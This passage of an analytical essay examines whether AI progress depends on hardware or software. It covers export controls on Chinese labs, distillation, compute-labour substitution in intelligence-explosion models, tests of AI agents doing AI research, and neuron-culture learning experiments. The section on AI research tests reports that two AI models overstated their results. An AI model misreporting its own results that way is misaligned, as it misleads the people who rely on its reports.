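Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Using chips more fully saves money but not FLOP, so on the usual definition of software progress the rate is closer to 1.7-fold. Both rates are well below even the threefold estimate. The factors are guesses by someone who says he has no experience of training language models, but it is encouraging that they attribute more of the saving to data than to algorithms, as Patel and Han's experiments did. GPT-2 is also a very weak model by today's standards, and methods that depend on scale would help little in a $73 run.

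Byrnes also questions an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put progress at about fourfold a year in 2025. Over seven years that would come to 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds hard to believe. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, their work is valuable, and the company might record a 1.5-fold software gain. But an outsider who multiplies that gain by the full increase in chips counts the same improvement twice.

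Benchmarks could also exaggerate progress if developers train specifically for them. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models' scores on benchmarks that large developers had reported with their scores on benchmarks that those developers hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such training probably accounts for only a small part of the trend.

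If data is the main source of software progress, the importance of hardware depends on how the data is made. A developer can pay experts to write better examples without buying more chips, but synthetic data takes compute and usually a strong model. Developers who lack both the compute and the model can still borrow from those who have them.

### Chinese developers and the chip shortage

American export controls restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have had to work with much less hardware than their American competitors. This is something like a natural experiment, because if hardware is the bottleneck, the Chinese developers should be far behind.

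Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, illustrates the country's chip shortage. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports a study of the site that Epoch AI published in November 2026. Epoch AI counted the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the site could use. From this and Huawei's sales, it estimated that the site has about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

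China has plenty of electricity, including at Horinger, but too few chips. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory are the main obstacle to increasing Huawei's production.

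A single data centre is a poor measure of the compute a developer can use for training, but broader comparisons still show a large gap between American and Chinese developers. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16-fold.

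### How far behind they are

The Chinese developers are fairly close behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a study reported by NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained weights. Sebastian Raschka, who works on language models, tracked how far such models were behind closed models at release. For each, he looked for the earliest closed model that had scored at least as well on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his results from December 2026.

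| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

These numbers slightly understate the usual lag, because an open-weight developer is closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and the lag had grown from 64 days to 93. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the frontier on Raschka's measure when Moonshot released it, although Axios' headline at the time was *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

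The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, also thinks closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, according to 4o4 AI. A joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 much less capable at cyberattacks than the latest American models. The true lag is probably somewhat longer than most of the published figures, perhaps six to ten months.

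### How long a lag the chip shortage should cause

If American and Chinese developers had equally good software at any given time and increased their compute at the same rate, hardware would be the only difference between them. The Chinese developers, with a sixteenth of the compute, would then lag by roughly the time it takes effective compute to grow 16-fold.

If compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the lag should be ln 16 / ln 15 years, or about 12 months. If software improves tenfold instead, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and the lag should be eight or nine months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress calculated an expected lag of 13 months and estimated the actual lag at 6.5 months.

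At those growth rates, a 6.5-month lag corresponds to a four- to eightfold effective gap, so Chinese developers seem to be making up a factor of two to four in some unexplained way. If the private benchmarks are right and the lag is closer to nine months, there may be little or nothing left to explain.

A short lag is poor evidence that hardware doesn't matter. When everyone's effective compute is growing 15-fold or more a year, even a severe shortage delays a developer by only about a year. The lag is short mostly because the whole field moves quickly, and some of that speed comes from buying chips.

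### Rented chips, copied methods and distillation

The simplest explanation for the missing factor is that Chinese developers have more hardware than the estimate allows. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that rented access to computers abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth. These amounts are very hard to measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the country's total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, but only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress puts it at 4.6 million. The estimate of a 16-fold gap in training compute could therefore easily be off by a factor of two.

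Chinese developers can also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. R1 came out 130 days after a closed model with the same score. If that model was o1's preview version, the compute needed fell tenfold in that time, a rate of more than 600-fold a year. Software doesn't improve that fast, but DeepSeek had the great advantage of knowing that the approach worked.

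But American companies are also free to copy Chinese methods, such as those DeepSeek published for saving memory and simplifying reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if they could copy what worked elsewhere.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that it lets Chinese developers generate training data on American hardware and save their own chips for other work. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

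The available evidence suggests that distillation saves a useful amount of compute but has limits. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scores 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scores 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%. The research model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of several improvements. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. A reduction of that size would be enough to account for the missing factor of two to four.

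People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Anthropic attributes the short lag to distillation and loopholes in the export controls, and argues that stopping the first and closing the second could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and would benefit from this policy. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that distillation could improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories had published genuine innovations. Both views fit the numbers reasonably well, because distillation could have supplied the last factor of two to four and the developers' own work most of the rest.

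Developers differ in more than hardware, and having plenty of it doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, but its Ergo model was further behind at release than any other in Raschka's comparison. xAI used about five times as much compute on Grok 4 as OpenAI used on GPT-5 and got a slightly worse model.

Leading the field may still require a large amount of compute. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which were among the developers with the most compute. Chinese developers have repeatedly come close to the leaders without overtaking them, and much of the help they received depended on somebody else having trained a larger model first. Their record is good evidence that a developer can follow the leaders with a tenth of the hardware, but much weaker evidence that the whole field could have reached the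 same point with a tenth of the hardware.

Users of open-weight models still need hardware to run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's configuration for running it uses at least 64 accelerator chips. On one index, the best open model of any size scored three points below the leading closed model, while the best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below it.

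New American controls may soon provide a clearer test of how much hardware matters. They threaten the overseas computing that Chinese developers rent, and Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. Losing all their rented and smuggled chips would leave the developers with about 55% of their present compute. On the same assumptions as before, that should eventually add two to three months to their lag, and more if the controls also slow the growth of their supply. A smaller effect would be the best evidence yet that better methods can replace hardware.

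## Whether more research can make up for less hardware

Better methods can replace hardware, but finding them takes hardware too. Researchers think of a change, code it and train models to see whether it helps. A laboratory that can't get more chips can still hire more people or run AI agents that do part of the researchers' work. How much this speeds up its software progress depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments.

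The answer matters most for what some people call a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research and improves the software, so the same chips can run more and better AI researchers. Progress then keeps accelerating without new hardware. If experiments are the bottleneck, the acceleration would soon stop.

### Compute and labour as substitutes

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. The usual choice for this question is

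F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is compute for research, L is research labour, γ is the weight of compute and F is research output. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Compute and labour are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding chips does not increase output.

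Suppose both inputs have equal weight, compute stays fixed and labour grows tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times its old level. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3 times its old level.

| Elasticity | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
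| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

The rows are nearly the same when labour doubles but differ greatly when it grows a thousandfold. Experience with small changes is therefore a poor guide to a world with millions of AI researchers. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 2 if that weight is a half and 10 if it is a tenth.

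Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, connect this formula to the speed of software progress:

rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the current algorithms and θ is a constant. A larger φ means past discoveries help more with later ones, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which earlier research considered possible. If σ is below 1, F can't pass its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

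### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the staff and compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

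Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. Researchers may have to test new methods on models nearly as large as the best current ones, and those models keep growing. So in the second version of the model, Whitfill and Wu used the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity isn't possible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

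The results differ because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute halves while training runs use five times as much of it, an experiment at 1% of the size of a frontier run costs 2.5 times as much. If wages rise by less than that and a company still spends a growing share of its budget on compute, it probably can't replace compute with staff.

The data aren't good enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used one unit of it for every three of training compute, in every year. They took this ratio from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

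Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but the assumption could badly distort the second result if the true ratio changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which probably explains much of its near-perfect fit.

The first result is fragile too. Whitfill and Wu write that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but in one check, calculating compute prices differently lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. Both later contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

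### How much compute past discoveries needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute the experiments behind them took.

Many innovations took very little computation to develop. The experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s at 20% utilisation could repeat them in about seven hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and a short run is enough to check them. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a way of dividing training among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

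Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. Limiting each project to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP needed rose about 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Some of this growth may occur only because researchers use more compute when they have more.

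Barnett's figures cover only the experiments that researchers published. A laboratory that tries twenty ideas to find one good one needs compute for all twenty. The figures also leave out much of the later large-scale testing and everything that closed laboratories keep private. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to economise, and under a cap they could have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner.

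Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain to just two scale-dependent improvements, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The Transformer took little computing power to discover, but it most benefited people who could train large models. A cap on hardware might therefore still allow most innovations to be discovered but remove most of their value.

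### Davidson's case

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks automated researchers could work around a shortage of compute for quite a long time. He starts from economists' estimates of ρ in other industries, which range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these imply that unlimited research labour could make software progress at most about 2 to 100 times faster. One estimate for American manufacturing, an elasticity of 0.7, implies a maximum speed-up of about six times.

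He considers any ceiling below ten implausible. Very large numbers of excellent researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop failing ones early and optimise all the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so he expects estimates from manufacturing to exaggerate the bottleneck. Those estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and they cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

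Davidson argues that progress is limited by the number of experiments researchers can run, not by compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near frontier scale matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen for ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

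That is decent evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence about a future with fixed hardware, because training runs grew throughout those ten years. If much of the measured progress came from methods that help more at larger scale, growing hardware contributed to that progress even as frontier experiments became scarcer.

Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which implies a ceiling on output of at least 32 times its current level. He argues that all values in this range give similar results until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But after a thousandfold increase in labour, output grows about 10-fold at −0.2 and 32-fold at 0, so compute could start to limit progress earlier than he suggests. He gives a 10–40% chance that software could deliver a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

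AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the supply of chips is fixed, each additional agent leaves less compute for experiments.

### A threshold for acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a test that doesn't depend on knowing σ. It multiplies three quantities:

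- how much software progress increases with research effort
- how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable
- how much capability increases as software improves

If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates with no growth in staff or chips.

The paper sets the first quantity to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. For the third, it estimates that a 1% improvement in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress would therefore keep accelerating on its own if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive.

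The best available figure is lower, at about 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive, and the paper spreads this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The true figure is probably even lower, since staff tend to overestimate such gains.

The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast software efficiency and research inputs grow. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates when it includes post-training, and research inputs still triple, the first quantity becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research inputs have probably more than tripled each year since companies began using AI agents heavily, which would raise the threshold again.

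Even if progress started to accelerate, the three quantities could shrink. Extra capability would add less to research as experiments became scarce, and some improvements, such as fuller use of each chip, can happen only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could replace human research labour, but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

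### Tests of AI researchers

All these models assume that AI can do research, and several groups tested this in 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The AI models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer AI models did better but still fell short, even though they had prior information about the method.

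The open-ended research test mentioned earlier gave agents more freedom. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, its organisers explain that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers. They instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and a separate allowance of chip time. The original authors then reviewed the results as conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

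Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, so money wasn't what limited them, and one declared the work finished seven hours early. The agents read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they struggled to choose a hypothesis worth a week of compute or to recognise when an approach had failed. When they reviewed their own work, they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but they mostly failed to fix them.

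Davidson expects automated researchers to save compute by choosing experiments well. Two papers are a small sample, but these agents chose badly, and more chips would probably have let them run a larger number of badly chosen experiments.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested newer models without internet access on a task that rewards a series of small improvements. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. None found a fundamentally new method, and the best runs combined techniques similar to those already published.

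### Progress inside the companies

AI agents that can't do research alone may still speed up human researchers. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though it considers that figure very uncertain.

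METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has no confidence in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warns that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

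Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

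By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* describes an October report from Google DeepMind in which the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the model's safety documentation lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

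According to The News International, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown in the few weeks after the October report, or he may have meant something broader than the index measures. The October report deserves more weight because it came with measurements.

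OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives compute a larger role. It reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, but the company's supply of compute had too, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

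In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses ready, though these were not necessarily valuable, because a company loses nothing by running a mediocre experiment on a chip that would otherwise sit idle.

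### What researchers can judge about their own work

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas, and thought coding would come first. They seem to have been right so far. In November 2026 OpenAI published another report on its own research, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant.

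Agents in that report completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. In one poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In another, researchers were willing to give up 40% of their human colleagues to keep their agents. Agents run on chips, so in both polls researchers preferred some compute to some human labour. Neither poll covered the chips that researchers need for experiments.

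Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent said Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. The company thinks the real figure is somewhat lower, according to the news site The Decoder. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended that Anthropic reframe its staff surveys, question more people and offer finer-grained answer choices. By October, informal Slack polls put the gain from Anthropic's best internal model at about 12-fold. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company.

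A rough calculation shows how much depends on that number. If software used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and compute's contribution didn't change, software progress must have sped up about 2.8-fold to raise the total 1.9-fold. Suppose that AI caused the whole acceleration by multiplying research labour, and that compute and labour have equal weight. If labour grew 12-fold, the elasticity of substitution is about 0.8, and compute is already holding research back. If it grew eightfold, the elasticity is 1, and if it grew 5.5-fold, the elasticity is 2. Staff estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so this acceleration is consistent with either side of the dispute.

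Staff can reliably report that they are waiting for chips, or that an agent finished a job they would otherwise have done, but they can't observe how fast the whole company would have moved with different resources. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would show which input is scarcer now, but little about the elasticity of substitution between the two. If both inputs have equal weights, doubling the researchers adds 33% to output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 46% at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases much better, but no manager has the experience to answer.

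The paper's preferred test is an experiment in which a laboratory randomly varies how much labour and compute each team gets. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI agents, since a company can change their number tenfold in an afternoon.

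## Learning experiments with living neurons

Some laboratories are trying to reduce the number of examples AI needs by using living neurons. If a dish of neurons could learn something useful in a few minutes, that would be a good reason to build computers partly from tissue, even if nobody understood how the neurons learned.

### Connecting neurons to a task

The Australian company Cortical Labs has run several of the best-known experiments. Its chief scientific officer, Brett Kagan, explains in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that the company grows its human neurons from small samples of blood or skin rather than taking them from brains. Technicians turn some of the sampled cells into stem cells and grow neurons from those. They spread the neurons in a thin layer over a microelectrode array, where the cells connect to one another over several weeks. Other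 laboratories use brain organoids, small balls of neural tissue grown from stem cells.

The cells have no senses, so a program has to encode the task as electrical pulses, using the choice of electrode, the pulse rate, or both to carry information. The array also records the neurons' spikes, and the program decodes them into actions, usually by counting them. More spikes in one region might move a paddle up, and more in another move it down. Each move changes the game and therefore the next pulses, which makes the set-up a closed loop. The program also has to give the cells feedback after a success or failure, since winning does not in itself reward neurons in a dish.

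Relatively few electrodes connect the neurons to the electronics. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) describes the CL1, Cortical Labs' commercial machine, as having about 800,000 human neurons and 60 usable electrodes, or about 13,000 neurons per electrode. Organoids are even harder to connect because a flat, rigid array touches only the neurons near the organoid's surface, according to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*.

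Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, traces this kind of work to Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which began building robots controlled by cultured rat neurons around 1999. In 2004 Thomas DeMarse used 25,000 rat neurons to fly a simulated fighter jet. Bakkum and colleagues later trained living networks to pursue a set goal, according to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*.

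### Training the tissue or training the reader

Conventional software handles both the input and the output in these experiments, so a system can improve without the cells learning anything. In reservoir computing, which *Minimal approach to neuro-inspired information processing* outlines, researchers deliberately leave the learning to the software. They send a signal into a network with many random connections and record the burst of activity that follows, which depends on both the latest input and what came shortly before. They then train only a simple program, called the readout, to match patterns of activity to answers. A pond could similarly take the place of the network, since a program could learn to tell from the ripples which stones had fallen in and when, without the water learning anything.

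In 2023, Feng Guo of Indiana University Bloomington and colleagues introduced Brainoware, which uses a human brain organoid as the reservoir. The team converted speech recordings into pulses, measured the organoid's response and used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the speakers apart. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* lists an accuracy of 78.0%, plus or minus 5.2 points. The team also used the organoid to predict the values of a chaotic equation and got a regression score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

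Brainoware's organoid contributed to the learning, along with the trained readout. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training, and the team saw the organoid's connections change. If the readout was equally well fitted before and after training, the 27-point gain came from the tissue. But the readout did the classifying, and it would have done some of it even with a reservoir that never changed. To find out what an organoid adds, researchers need to train the same readout directly on the input signals. If it does as well without the organoid, the tissue is unnecessary.

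### Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tried to train the tissue itself. They grew roughly 800,000 to a million mouse or human cortical cells on each array and connected them to a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle must intercept a bouncing ball. The ball's height determined which of eight electrodes delivered pulses, and its distance determined the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 per second. Fixed rules turned spikes in the "motor" regions into movements of the paddle.

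The feedback was based on neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that neural systems change themselves, or act on their surroundings, to make their inputs more predictable. After a hit, the cells received a short, regular burst on all eight electrodes. After a miss, they received four seconds of random pulses, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If the theory is right, the cells should settle into activity that avoids the random pulses, which in this game means hitting the ball.

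The researchers compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the last fifteen.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Source | Longer rallies over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | Yes |
| Neurons given no information about the game | 42 | 20 cultures | No |
| An array with liquid but no cells | 80 | 6 arrays | No |
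| Random noise from a computer | 38 | 3 random seeds | No |

By the last fifteen minutes, both the human and mouse cultures averaged longer rallies than every control group, although the human cultures had started out worse than most of the controls. Other measures were less consistent. For instance, the mouse cultures did not miss the opening ball significantly less often than the arrays without cells.

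In another 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues varied what happened after a miss. Cultures improved during a session when they received the usual random pulses. They did not improve significantly when silence replaced the pulses, or when the ball bounced and play continued. Information about the ball was therefore not enough to produce significant improvement, and the feedback had some effect on how the cells played.

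It is less clear that the cells linked the feedback to what they had done. Four seconds of random pulses might shift a culture's activity in a helpful direction regardless of when they came. A good test would be to give a second culture the same pulses at the same times, triggered by the first culture's misses. If both improved equally, the link between action and consequence would not matter. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation unconnected to the game among the experiments still to do. They also seem to overstate their statistical evidence. The 239 sessions with playing neurons came from only 20 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent, but the very small p-values seem to have been calculated as if they were.

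Cultures that played three sessions a day for three days did not improve significantly from one day to the next, and appeared to relearn the game each time. The researchers suggest this is expected because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory.

### Whether the cells learned or were sentient

In a 2023 letter to *Neuron*, Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected to the words "learning" and "sentience" in the Pong paper, which the journal had published. The paper had defined sentience narrowly, as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Kagan's team defended its terms in a reply.

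The critics seem to be right about "sentience". A program that learns Pong by trial and error also responds to inputs and adapts internally, so it would meet the definition too, but few people would call it sentient. Most readers take the word to mean the ability to feel, which the experiment did not test. Kagan has since told Scientific American that the system is not "even as complex as an insect".

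"Learning" is easier to defend. The cultures' play improved during a session, but only when they received feedback, which is enough to call it learning in a weak sense. Many people would also expect a learner to keep what it has learned, which the Pong cultures did not do. Cortical Labs' researchers were more careful in 2026, when they declined to call a later result "memory" because they had not yet defined the term.

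### Balancing a pole

Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues used a different kind of feedback in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*. They trained peppercorn-sized organoids grown from mouse stem cells to keep a virtual pole upright on a moving cart, a standard exercise in control engineering that is a little like balancing a ruler on the palm of a hand. The strength of the pulses sent to the organoid indicated the angle of the pole, and the organoid's spikes determined the force on the cart, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*.

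An attempt ended when the pole fell. If the pole had stayed up longer on average over the last five attempts than over the last twenty, the program sent the organoid no training signal. Otherwise, it sent one before the next attempt. A reinforcement learning algorithm chose which neurons received the signal by trying different options and keeping those that helped.

Organoids trained this way reached the researchers' threshold for success 46% of the time, compared with 4.5% for organoids that received randomly chosen training signals. The random-signal group is a better control than any in the Pong study because both groups were stimulated. Extra stimulation alone cannot explain the tenfold difference, so the choice of signals must have mattered.

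In the pole experiment, however, tissue and software shared the learning. The tissue changed, but the algorithm recorded which changes helped and decided what to try next. The Pong experiment used the same two kinds of feedback throughout, and no program searched for better ones. The pole experiment is therefore good evidence that a computer can push neural tissue into a useful state, but weaker evidence that the tissue can find one unaided.

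That state also faded quickly. The organoids practised for 15 minutes and then rested for 45, after which their performance was back to where it had started. David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, thinks longer-lasting learning will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions. He also says the aim is to study the brain and treat disease, not to replace computers.

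### Doom

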